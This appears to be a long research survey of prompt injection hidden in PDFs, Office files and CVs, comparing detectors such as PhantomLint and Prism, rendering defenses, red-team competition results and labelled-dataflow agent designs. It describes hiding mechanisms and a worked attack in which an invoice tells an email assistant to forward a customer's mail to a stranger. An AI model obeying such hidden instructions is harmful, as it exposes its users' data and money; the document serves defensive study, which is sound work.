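Detectors that use text alone also produce false positives. An article about prompt injection may print dozens of instructions in plain view. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) notes that these detectors cannot tell such an article from one that hides its instructions.

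Zhang and colleagues tested three text classifiers on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had hidden content. Their published rates correspond to the following counts.

| Classifier | Caught, out of 100 | False positives, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

DataSentinel caught most of the manipulated CVs only because it flagged nearly everything. The other two detectors looked for commands, but most of the hidden content was a plausible list of qualifications. The researchers' own detectors had already found the 100 CVs, so this test cannot show what those detectors miss.

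Meta's PromptGuard did better in Thienpreecha and Subramanian's test, where every malicious file contained an instruction, but still caught only 25% of those files from the extracted text.

### Rules for file structure

A structure scanner checks a file before it is converted. Liu and Ming built one for the PDF mechanisms they had cataloged. It looks for conditions that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text, words that are not drawn on the page, or fonts with incomplete information about their letters. It does not consider what the text says.

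The scanner flagged all 25 of the researchers' own test files, as expected, since they had written a rule for each one. It flagged five of seven files from someone else's open-source toolkit. The other two hid text in places the study's 25 mechanisms don't cover.

Its results on ordinary files are a better guide to how useful it would be. Liu and Ming ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, which they treated as harmless. The table shows the share of files with at least one finding in each family.

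| Family | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Unseen text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The font findings are so common in academic papers because many scientists use the typesetting software TeX, and TeX-based tools often embed fonts without the table that matches codes to letters. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these findings by hand and found no attacks.

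Liu and Ming also tested filters that products already use. OpenDataLoader, the only extractor in their tests that advertises protection against hidden instructions, removed text that matched its rules but missed other kinds of hidden text. Kimi's service also seemed to remove some hidden passages, but not all. Liu and Ming conclude that existing filters address only part of the hidden-text problem, and that none checks whether the extracted text means the same as the page.

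Stricter rules would catch more hidden content, but legitimate software also writes invisible text. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a talk for the PDF Association, gives scanned documents as an example. An office machine can recognize the words in a scan and add them as a transparent layer that makes the document searchable, as Canon's *Searchable PDF Files* explains. A rule against all transparent text would flag every such scan. Comparing the layer with the picture would clear most of them, because both contain the same words.

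### Checking the text against the page

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, makes this kind of comparison for PDFs and web pages. (For Office files, Li's Prism has a checking mode.) Murray released PhantomLint in August 2025. It works in five steps:

1. It divides the document into small blocks of text.
2. It compares each block with ten phrases typical of hidden instructions, using a small language model that measures similarity in meaning, and drops the blocks that contain nothing similar.
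3. For each remaining block, it draws the part of the page that the block occupies and runs OCR on the picture.
4. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR result.
5. It raises an alarm if the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage.

PhantomLint counts text as unseen if OCR can't find it at the position given in the file. This check doesn't depend on how someone hid the text. The area OCR searches has to be small, because the same words might be visible elsewhere on the page. OCR can also read letters that are too faint for people, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

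Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. It found the hidden instruction in all 26 files made for the test and in all 113 real documents that had one, most of them CVs and preprints. It correctly ignored six documents whose instructions were visible. The other 3,257 were papers accepted for ICML 2025, and it flagged three of them, all wrongly. In two, OCR had misread non-English letters, and in the third the print was very small.

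The published false positive rate of about 0.092% comes from these three papers out of 3,257, so it doesn't cover the other kinds of document. With so few errors, the true rate for such papers could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.27%.

The perfect catch rate probably overstates how well the tool works. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases much like the ten on PhantomLint's list, so the sample left out instructions with unusual wording. ICML's organizers had reported hidden instructions in a handful of accepted papers that summer, yet PhantomLint found none. Their authors may have removed the text from the final versions, or the tool may have missed it.

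Zhang and colleagues needed to find hidden keywords as well as instructions, so they could not start from a list of typical commands. They built two detectors that both used GPT-5. One applies structural rules to find text that a reader is unlikely to see, then asks the model whether that text looks like deliberate manipulation. The other gives the model images of the pages and the extracted text, and asks which text is missing from the images. The researchers compared the detectors on 62,029 CVs and checked samples by hand to estimate what share of the alarms were real.

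| | Rules, then model | Page images and text |
|---|---|---|
| CVs flagged | 793 | 602 |
| Alarms that were real | 86% | 93% |
| Average time | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |

Decorative lettering and watermark fragments triggered false alarms from the rules. The second detector's false alarms came mostly from GPT-5 misclassifying visible text as hidden. The two detectors rarely made the same mistake. The researchers checked 100 of the 517 CVs that both had flagged, and all were real cases. They also checked 100 CVs that both had cleared and found nothing hidden.

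This comparison leaves out about a quarter of the CVs, mainly because the second detector ran out of time. Unusually long documents caused most of these failures. The researchers used the faster detector for their count across all 196,682 CVs. They estimated that it would cost about $20 in total, compared with $2,680 for the other.

### An F1 score of 0.960

Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained a detector on examples instead of writing all its rules by hand. The detector uses both features of a PDF's structure and the text extracted from it. Their benchmark, CrackedPDFs, appeared in July 2026 and contains 29,322 generated PDFs, of which 9,774 have a hidden instruction.

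On 2,919 test files, the detector caught 971 of the 973 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. The published summary of this result is an F1 score of 0.960, which combines two measures:

- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real. There were 971 real alarms out of 1,049, or 92.6%.
- *Recall* is the share of malicious files that the detector catches. It caught 971 of 973, or 99.8%.

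F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both measures are high.

A third of the test files were malicious, so a detector that flagged every file would score 0.5. Several alternatives did poorly compared with that baseline. A set of simple rules scored 0.623, two models trained on structure alone scored 0.502 and 0.651, and PromptGuard scored 0.390. PromptGuard was usually right when it flagged a file, but its score was low because it missed many malicious files.

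Artificial files can make a test too easy, because the software that produces them may leave traces unrelated to hiding text, and a detector can learn to recognize those instead. The researchers therefore paired each malicious test file with a harmless one made from the same original document. Their detector gave the malicious file the higher score in all 973 pairs.

The precaution was justified, because another model that used only the words in the extracted text got a perfect score partly by relying on marker words that the file generator had added. Thienpreecha and Subramanian therefore do not count that result as evidence that text alone is enough.

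They also warn that their detector may not work as well on real PDFs. All the original documents were synthetic, one page long and built from 14 templates, and no attacker was trying to get past the detector. When they tested it on one kind of hiding they had left out of its training, it ranked the malicious file above its partner in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Alarms in 100,000 files

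When malicious files are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an organization receives 100,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches all 100. The table shows the results at three of the false positive rates above.

| False positive rate | False alarms | All alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.092% (PhantomLint, ICML papers) | about 92 | about 192 | 52% |
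| 4.0% (CrackedPDFs detector, test files) | about 4,000 | about 4,100 | 2.4% |
| 6.81% (Liu and Ming's scanner, font findings in academic papers) | about 6,800 | about 6,900 | 1.4% |

At two minutes per alarm, a person would need a working day to check PhantomLint's alarms and about 230 hours to check the scanner's. The CrackedPDFs detector would have an F1 score of about 0.05 here, even with the same error rate as before. Its benchmark score was high partly because a third of the benchmark's files were malicious.

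Liu and Ming suggest using the font findings to choose files for a slower comparison of text and page, not to block files outright. At Murray's average speed for academic papers, running PhantomLint on all 100,000 files would take one laptop about 79 days. The scanner could check them all in under nine hours, and running PhantomLint on only the 6,900 flagged files would then take five or six days. The saving is worthwhile only if the scanner flags the malicious files.

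The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the files come from. About 1% of CVs contain hidden material, so 92% of the alarms from a detector as accurate as PhantomLint would be real. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 124,000, and at that rate the same detector would raise more than 100 false alarms for every real one.

False alarms matter more when someone acts on them. A court that relied only on automatic alarms would eventually accuse someone who had merely used an unusual font. In 2026, a judge in Connecticut took away a litigant's right to file documents electronically for hiding instructions to AI systems in a court filing. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes this as apparently the first such sanction in a US court. In that case, a person had noticed something unusual about the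 filing and looked more closely, according to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*.

### False claims and changed order

A detector can look for text that addresses a model and that the page does not show. Few harmless files contain text with both features, which helps explain PhantomLint's low false positive rate. Detection is therefore a reasonable defense against the simple instructions that people have so far hidden in preprints and CVs. All those that Zhang and colleagues found were readable sentences of a familiar kind. A product can remove invisible characters without first detecting an instruction. It is harder to defend against an attacker who knows how the detector works, and none of these studies tested that case.

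A false claim offers only one of the two clues, because it does not resemble an instruction. PhantomLint would therefore drop the carpenter's invented deposit in its second step and never compare it with the page. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters that classify incoming text have a similar limit. They usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. Wermelinger makes the same point about CVs, where software can easily spot a command to recommend the applicant but cannot easily tell an exaggerated job title from an accurate one.

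A tool that compares all the text with the visible page can find the deposit, just as Zhang and colleagues' detectors found hidden skills. It then has to identify which differences matter. That is fairly easy for a CV, where a concealed list of qualifications has little honest purpose. In an Office file, speaker notes, hidden rows and rescaled numbers also differ from the visible page, but most of these differences are innocent. Finding omissions requires the reverse comparison. PhantomLint looks for words that are missing from the page, so it would not detect that an extractor had dropped the pump's pressure limit.

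Reordered text offers neither clue, since no words are added or missing. Liu and Ming's scanner can flag a page whose order is ambiguous, but it never marks the finding as high-confidence, because ordinary columns and tables can also make the order ambiguous. A better tool would have to work out the right order itself. Wermelinger suggests extracting words by their position on the page, which is fast and needs only moderate computing power, but no fixed rule gives the right order for every layout.

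## Would it be enough for models to see only what people see?

A detector has to tell harmful hidden text from the harmless kind. A product could avoid that decision by giving the model only what a person would see on opening the file. The invented deposit in the carpenter's invoice would then never reach the model, whatever its wording. The argument for this defense has three premises:

1. The harm comes from content that people could not check.
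2. Rendering a file first removes that content.
3. People would notice anything harmful that remains.

Rendering keeps most hidden text from a model if the product renders every page. But models also follow visible instructions, and often no person looks at the pages a model reads.

### Gemini with 80 pages and with 120

Liu and Ming consider rendering the strongest defense against false text in PDFs, if a product applies it consistently. Their best evidence is that Gemini's web chat let through none of the 25 PDF mechanisms on one-page files, while Google's API let through 12. This difference would be expected if the web chat works from pictures of the pages, but Liu and Ming could only infer that from the answers.

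Rendering longer documents takes more computation, so a product might render only short ones. Liu and Ming tested for this by adding harmless pages before the altered one. The table shows how many mechanisms in each family worked.

| Pages | Replacement text (of 3) | Unseen text (of 11) | Reading order (of 3) | Font decoding (of 8) | Total (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
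| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 21 |

On 120-page files, Gemini's web chat let through more mechanisms than Google's API had on short files, and as many as GPT-5.4, the most exposed model in the study. The most likely explanation is that Gemini switches to extracted text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. The chat showed no notice of the change, so someone who had tested it on a short file would have trusted its summary of a long contract too much.

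These results are for Gemini 3, and Google may have changed the web chat since. They still show that a product has to render every page or refuse files that are too long. Anthropic publishes such a limit, 600 PDF pages per request, or 100 for models that can take in less text at once. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also send the model the PDF's extracted text along with the page images, so a developer who wants the model to see only the images has to convert the pages to images before uploading them.

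### Four models in Notion

Office files provide similar evidence. Li tested Notion, an application for notes and documents that lets users choose which company's model answers their questions. Li imported the five crafted documents from the October tests and asked each of four models about each document ten times.

| Model | Misleading answers, out of 50 | Looked at the rendered document |
|---|---|---|
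| Kimi K3 | 50 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | No |
| GLM-5.3-max | 40 | Only for the pump manual |
| Grok-4.6-xhigh | 0 | Yes |

All four models began with extracted text, and Kimi and DeepSeek answered from that text alone. Grok also used a vision model on the rendered documents and was not misled by any of the files. GLM did this only for the pump manual with the safety limit in its footer, the only document it got right every time.

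The GLM result is more informative because a difference in ability between models cannot explain it. But there were only five documents, and the manual may have been the easiest for GLM.

Grok had the extracted text as well as the page, so its success is evidence for comparing the two rather than withholding one. But the results for the PDF services show that a model given both may not compare them. Li does not explain why Grok did better. Perhaps a model that chooses to look at the page is already checking the text against it.

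### Prism: calculating the human view

Li's own defense, Prism (November 2026), avoids drawing most Word and Excel files at all. The Office standard determines whether a sentence is hidden, whether a footer belongs on the page and how a number format changes a total, so a program can work out all three from the file. For a file *f*, Li writes the resulting human view as

*C(f)* = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(*f*)))))

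The calculation runs from the inside out:

1. *Atoms* collects every piece of text in the file, including cells, footers and text boxes.
2. *Visible* drops the pieces that the default view hides.
3. *Display* applies the formatting rules to stored values.
4. *Order* arranges the pieces as the standard prescribes.
5. *Serialize* joins them into one text for the model.

In the budget spreadsheet, the stored 1,000,000 becomes 1,000 at the third step. In the pump manual, the first step collects the footer along with the main text, so the model receives the 80 psi limit. Prism removes white text only if the page behind it is also white, because white letters on a colored page are easy to read.

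The standard leaves some matters open, such as where a floating text box appears. In Li's example, a Word paragraph reads "the contract is valid" and a separate text box contains the word "not". A program that draws the box inside the sentence reverses the sentence's meaning, and another program may put the box elsewhere.

For these cases Prism has a *render oracle*, which draws the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look. A vision model, Gemini 4 in Li's tests, reads both pictures. If the text is in the same order in both, Prism uses that order; otherwise it reports the passage as ambiguous.

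### Prism's results

Prism recovered what a person would see in all five crafted documents. Li then made the 28 extra files mentioned earlier, seven for each of four mechanisms, varying the values, wording and hiding places. Prism's text matched what a person would see in all 28 files and never misled the three models. With an ordinary extractor's text, the models had given only wrong answers.

Li wrote both the rules and the test files, and all 28 files used mechanisms that the rules were meant to handle. The result therefore shows that the rules work for more than the original five documents, but it is little evidence of how they would handle mechanisms that Li did not anticipate.

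The render oracle was tested separately on 26 slide layouts. It found the right order for all 14 that had a single clear order, including eight that Li had designed to mislead. The two programs agreed on every layout except a slide with two text boxes on top of each other, and Prism flagged that slide.

Prism can also leave a product's extractor in place and check its output. In this mode it flagged 5 of 193 ordinary Office files, a false positive rate of 2.6%. With so few flags, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. Several of the five files contained a real divergence, such as text off the edge of a slide, but no attack. The 193 files came from a collection for testing software, which may not resemble a company's own documents.

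The part of Prism that applies the rules takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, much less than an ordinary extractor takes. The render oracle takes about 12 seconds, so the average time depends on how often Prism uses it. In Li's sample of real files, about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations had floating or positioned text. Those shares imply an average of about half a second for a spreadsheet, 2.5 seconds for a Word document and 12 seconds for a presentation.

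Prism's rules do not yet cover the text of slides, or charts and printed headers in Excel. Older Office formats, encrypted files and pictures are outside its scope. The standard does not determine whether a person can read very small print or letters that blend into a background picture, and Li has not yet tested the render oracle on such text. The oracle uses a language model to read the pictures, so visible text on the page might influence that model.

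### Time, money and wrong digits

Liu and Ming's PDF study has no equivalent of Prism, and the choice there was between rendering a file and scanning its structure. On the same computer, rendering a PDF and running OCR took over 20 seconds on average, while their scanner took under 0.3 seconds. But the scanner does not work out which words a reader would see. If a product rendered only the files that the scanner flagged, anything the scanner missed would reach the model as extracted text.

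Pictures also use more tokens than the text they replace. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) measured this with Pictionary, a defense that turns untrusted text into pictures before a model receives it. One picture took about 700 tokens with GPT models and 1,350 with Claude and Kimi, while the text it replaced took about 60 tokens in a typical customer-service task and 500 in a programming task. The total bill rose less, by 26% to 55%, because the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions remained text.

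Using only page images for PDFs could save money. Anthropic charges for both the image of each page and its text, which it estimates at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens.

Errors may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Zhang and colleagues asked ten models to copy out the text from pictures of pages. Every model got at least 97% of the words right, but for words that contained a digit or were part of an email or web address, accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 92.7% of these words right, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors. Models often dropped or repeated a digit in long account numbers. An assistant that pays the carpenter from a picture of the invoice could therefore get the account number wrong even if it reads the amount correctly.

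Performance fell most on programming tasks, because an agent that edits a file has to quote the existing code exactly. With pictures, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that failed because the quoted code did not match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. The model could retry failed edits, so its success rate on whole tasks fell less, from 66% to 57%. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56%, and Kimi K2.6's stayed at 65%. On customer-service tasks, none of the three models lost more than about two percentage points.

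Questions that draw on two parts of a document can also be harder to answer from pictures than from text. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who did not run the Office or audio studies, gave six models the same documents as text and as page images. On ordinary questions, every model's score with images was at least 93% of its score with text. On questions that combined two passages, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, kept only 62% of its text score and GPT-5-nano kept 89%. The other four kept at least 97%, so the loss depends more on the model than on rendering itself.

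### Programs draw the same file differently

The second premise holds only if a file has one correct appearance. *Anecdotal Survey of Variations in Path Stroking among Real-world Implementations* (2020) shows that this is not always so. It compared how several programs drew the same four curves in a PDF. Adobe Acrobat and Firefox earned the top grade, Chrome drew only one curve correctly, and Foxit's drawing spilled over the text above it.

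Liu and Ming's search for PDF mechanisms also supports this. Programs handled 154 groups of test files differently. For 82 of those groups, every program extracted the same text, so the difference must have been in how the page looked. The test files were deliberately unusual, so these figures do not show how often ordinary documents look different from one program to another.

Office files have the same problem. One of the two programs in Prism's render oracle misreads the number format in the budget spreadsheet. A product that relied on that program to draw the sheet would give its model the wrong total, even though nobody had hidden anything. Prism avoids the error by calculating values from the standard and using the pictures only for layout.

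Comparing several programs exposes some disagreements, but it takes more work and cannot reveal an error that all of them share. A simpler solution is to show the user the same picture that the model receives. Both then at least see the same page, even if another program would draw it differently.

### Text that only some people receive

If a product gave its model only pixels, the model would see what sighted people see but miss the picture descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind users. A model can describe a picture itself, but it can't recover facts that only the author knew. For example, if the carpenter's invoice includes a photograph of the finished bookcase, the photograph's description might name the wood.

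Rendering can also help blind users. If an invoice shows $480 but its replacement text gives $4,800, a screen reader may read out the wrong price. An assistant that relies on the same stored text would repeat the mistake, while one that reads the rendered page would give the price shown. Blind users benefit most from a product that keeps both versions and reports where they differ.

Other unseen material, including the speaker notes that Prism leaves out, is useful to everyone. A picture of a spreadsheet shows the total but not the formula behind it, so a model that sees only the picture can't explain how the author calculated the total. A product could leave such material out by default and offer to include it when the user's question requires it. This is easier for a chat assistant, which has the question, than for a system that converts files in advance.

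### What rendering leaves in the file

Rendering removes text that doesn't show on the page, but a model can still detect things that people miss, such as very faint print, text that appears when an image is shrunk, or a sound that only the microphone picked up.

Pictionary doesn't protect against prompt injections in material that is already a picture, such as a screenshot or a scan. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), which tested models with no defense in place, pictures adapted to a particular model succeeded as prompt injections 47% of the time on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

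Visible instructions also remain. If the carpenter's invoice contained an instruction to AI assistants in ordinary black type, rendering would reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments test this situation, because Pictionary draws all text, including any instructions, in black on white.

Seven professional testers spent 144 hours looking for instructions that would work, and the researchers used two automated methods to find more. They then tried all of these instructions on agents handling simulated banking tasks. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

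| Model | Instructions as text | Instructions in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

Rendering made a large difference for Haiku, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi. For the two most capable models, the improvement was about one case out of just over 40. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was almost as vulnerable as before.

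### Why pictures carry less authority

The reduction is a benefit of rendering beyond the removal of hidden text. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training, in which companies teach models to follow instructions mostly with text examples and usually present pictures as things to describe. When the researchers gave six models one instruction as text and a conflicting one in a picture, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text. Reading untrusted text aloud to two audio models also reduced the success rate of attacks, from 27% to 1% on one and from 51% to 16% on the other.

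If training causes the effect, different training could weaken it. The researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions in pictures, and attacks through pictures then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Companies increasingly train models to operate computers from screenshots, which could also make such attacks succeed more often.

Liu and colleagues tested whether pictures protect models by making instructions harder to read, and found that this is mostly not the reason. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could copy out more than 90% of the instructions to add something to an answer or change its format, but followed only 38% of the first kind and 58% of the second. When the user gave permission to follow instructions on the page, it followed all of them. The model had evidently read the instructions and usually treated them as content.

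How often models follow instructions in a page image depends on the instruction and the model. When the instruction was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, Qwen3-VL-8B complied in 78% of cases, compared with 99% when the document was text. The other five models almost never complied with that instruction from a page image. Allowing an attacker several attempts closed most of the gap between text and images for Qwen and Gemini on the two milder instructions, but not for GPT-5-nano.

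Protection also conflicts with accuracy. Larger type and sharper images each made Qwen follow the replacement instruction at least 25 percentage points more often. Blurrier pages were safer, but Qwen also answered ordinary questions from them less accurately. A company that improves its page images so that the model misreads fewer digits may therefore weaken the protection that rendering provides.

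### Pages that nobody reads

The third premise treats visible text as text that someone has read. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that attackers only need a place that the system reads and the user does not inspect. The last page of a 120-page contract can be such a place even if every word on it is in large black type, because people often upload a document to avoid reading it.

In many products, nobody opens the file. An agent that compares 30 shops' websites reads pages that its user may never visit, and a recruiter's software may reject a CV before a person looks at it. A person may also notice an instruction in an email only after the assistant has acted on it.

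Limiting models to what people can see would still help after something goes wrong, because anyone investigating could find the instruction or false claim by opening the file, without special software. Attackers would also run a greater risk of being caught, especially with documents that several people will read, such as research papers.

The first premise fails for a similar reason. A visible instruction can do as much harm as a hidden one if nobody checks it. A model can also misread a digit on a page that everyone can see. The defense is therefore strongest when a person has inspected the whole file before asking a model about it, as with the carpenter's one-page invoice.

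### Showing the model view

A product could leave the extracted text as it is and show it to the user. This keeps notes and picture descriptions, and a blind user can have the text read aloud. The user could easily find the invented deposit on a one-page invoice, but would have to compare two versions of a long report line by line. A missing footer would be especially hard to spot, because nothing in the text would show that it was gone.

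Users would have less to check if they were shown only the differences. Prism's checking mode already sorts these into hidden content, missing content, changed values and changed order. Its false positive rate is 2.6%, so someone who uploads only harmless files would get a notice about once in 39 files, which seems tolerable. Prism keeps the rate that low by ignoring cases where whole lines have only changed places, so it would miss some changes of order that matter. Notices also help only if someone is there to read them, and many agents run with no one watching.

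### Labeling what is hidden

A product could also give the model everything and mark what a person would not see. It might label a passage as speaker notes, or note that a cell stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000. The model could then answer a question about the visible total and still use the stored value for a calculation.

There is some evidence that models use such information well. When Google's coding agent Antigravity found both values in Li's spreadsheet, it reported the discrepancy to the user. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests on web pages, models followed fewer injections when the page's structure showed where a sentence came from. But neither study tested explicit labels, so the effect of labels on false claims is unknown.

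Labels have two weaknesses that deletion does not. The model still receives the text, so it may ignore the label and repeat the claim. An attacker could also write text that imitates a label and makes a false claim look official. Both methods depend on software that can recognize unseen text. If a false font table turns $480 into $4,800, no passage is hidden, and the software has to check the drawn page to find that the amounts differ.

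Whether to delete or label unseen material depends on how much honest use it has. A recruiter loses little by deleting text that a CV doesn't show. An accountant who asks how a budget was put together needs the hidden rows and formulas, so for spreadsheets it makes more sense to label them and let the accountant decide.

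## What limits the damage when hidden content reaches the model?

Other protections assume that some hidden content will get past deletion or labeling, and try to limit what it can make the model do.

Suppose a stranger has tampered with the carpenter's invoice on its way to the customer's inbox. The page still shows $480 for the bookcase and $60 for delivery. The extracted text also contains the invented $200 deposit and an instruction to send the customer's recent emails to an outside address. The customer has an assistant that can read and send email, and asks it to tell their partner the total.

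| Protection | When it acts | Effect on the instruction | Effect on the false deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source marking | As the text enters the model's input | A label shows that it came from an attachment | None |
| Training | As the model processes the text | The model should treat it as content and continue with the task | None |
| Limits on permissions | When the agent tries to send an email | Software blocks the email to the outside address | None, because the email to the partner is allowed |
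| Confirmation | Just before an email goes out | The customer can refuse the unfamiliar address | The customer may notice that $740 is wrong |

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model that generates attacks, to both train and test its models. The tests include indirect injections, which can arrive in emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or the output of tools. These attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's report on the safety tests of its later model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives a rate of 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement may be smaller against an attacker with different methods, because the models were trained against GPT-Red's attacks.

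*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks succeeded every time against two training methods used together. One method teaches a model to separate instructions from data, and the other teaches it whose instructions take priority.

### Marking where text came from

Besides tagging a tool's output, developers can mark outside text more strongly. Spotlighting, for example, uses a structured prompt or encodes the text so that it looks different from the user's words. It needs few extra resources and no new training.

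Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), object that models have no way to give some tokens more privilege than others, so an attacker can include a similar marker or claim a higher priority.

### Fifteen attempts

The most useful current comparison comes from a public competition in attacking AI agents, run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to change what the agent did without the user noticing. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

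Gray Swan built a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from its competitions. The attacks try to make tool-using agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The table combines results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026.

| Model | At least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
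| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1%. Repeated attempts can raise the success rate sharply. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a computer, the rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200.

The benchmark favors new models, because its attacks were successful against older ones. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions, since attackers tailor their work to the model they are attacking. The results also depend on the choice of attacks. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's September report used nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%.

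### Attackers that adapt

A real attacker can also revise an attack that fails, so Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practiced on the same coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and delivered through screenshots or the text of web pages. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

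| Task | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The added safeguards include *probes*, which check tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second program also checked the agent's actions and blocked dangerous ones. No attack succeeded in 110 scenarios. This is a good result, but it is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% in similar scenarios, and the attacks did not adapt to Fable 5.1.

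In the test with the stronger coding attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. All the successful attacks were on requests answered by another model. Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests can pass a request to an older model, and about 64% of the requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks. Still, a user who chooses a resistant model may get an answer from a less resistant one.

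Anthropic calls the coding test highly permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact task and risk detection if they try 200 times. But an attacker can send one message to many people. If an attack had a 0.1% chance of working on each assistant, sending it to 1,000 inboxes would produce one success on average.

These results are grouped by the agent's task, so they don't give a separate rate for text hidden in PDFs or Office files. They also don't cover audio. In the July 2026 benchmark of instructions hidden beneath a user's voice, about half of the attacks succeeded.

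### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Kolluri and colleagues propose a design that doesn't rely on a model recognizing an attack. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on an earlier Microsoft system, FIDES. It would handle the customer's request like this:

1. A *planner* model receives the request and decides what to do.
2. The invoice's text goes into a variable, a named container that the planner can pass to tools without seeing what is inside.
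3. A second model, isolated from the rest of the system, reads the invoice and works out the total. Its answer goes into another variable.
4. The planner calls the email tool with the partner's address and the variable that holds the total.
5. Ordinary software checks the call against fixed rules before the email goes out.

The planner never receives the hidden instruction, so it can't follow it. The second model does receive it, but there the instruction can only change the answer. Schneier and Raghavan argue that separate models double the attack surface, but that is less of a concern when one of them can't act.

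The software in the fifth step relies on labels. Every piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels. Some tasks require the planner to read a variable's contents. After that, all its decisions count as untrusted, and it needs a person's approval for consequential actions such as making a payment.

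A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may receive a text based on both. Even if the planner read the invoice and followed its instruction, the software would stop the email, because the stranger is not listed as a reader of the customer's messages.

This guarantee depends on correct labels. The design assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. If a product trusted every uploaded file because the user had supplied it, the product would also trust the hidden instruction.

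### The cost in completed tasks

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work, earlier designs of this kind had reduced the task completion rate by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the protected agent must work alone, while the unprotected agent can take any action. Many real products ask the user before consequential actions, so the researchers counted how many approvals each design needed. The table shows their results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

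| Design | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Adds labels and rules | 35.5% | 32 |
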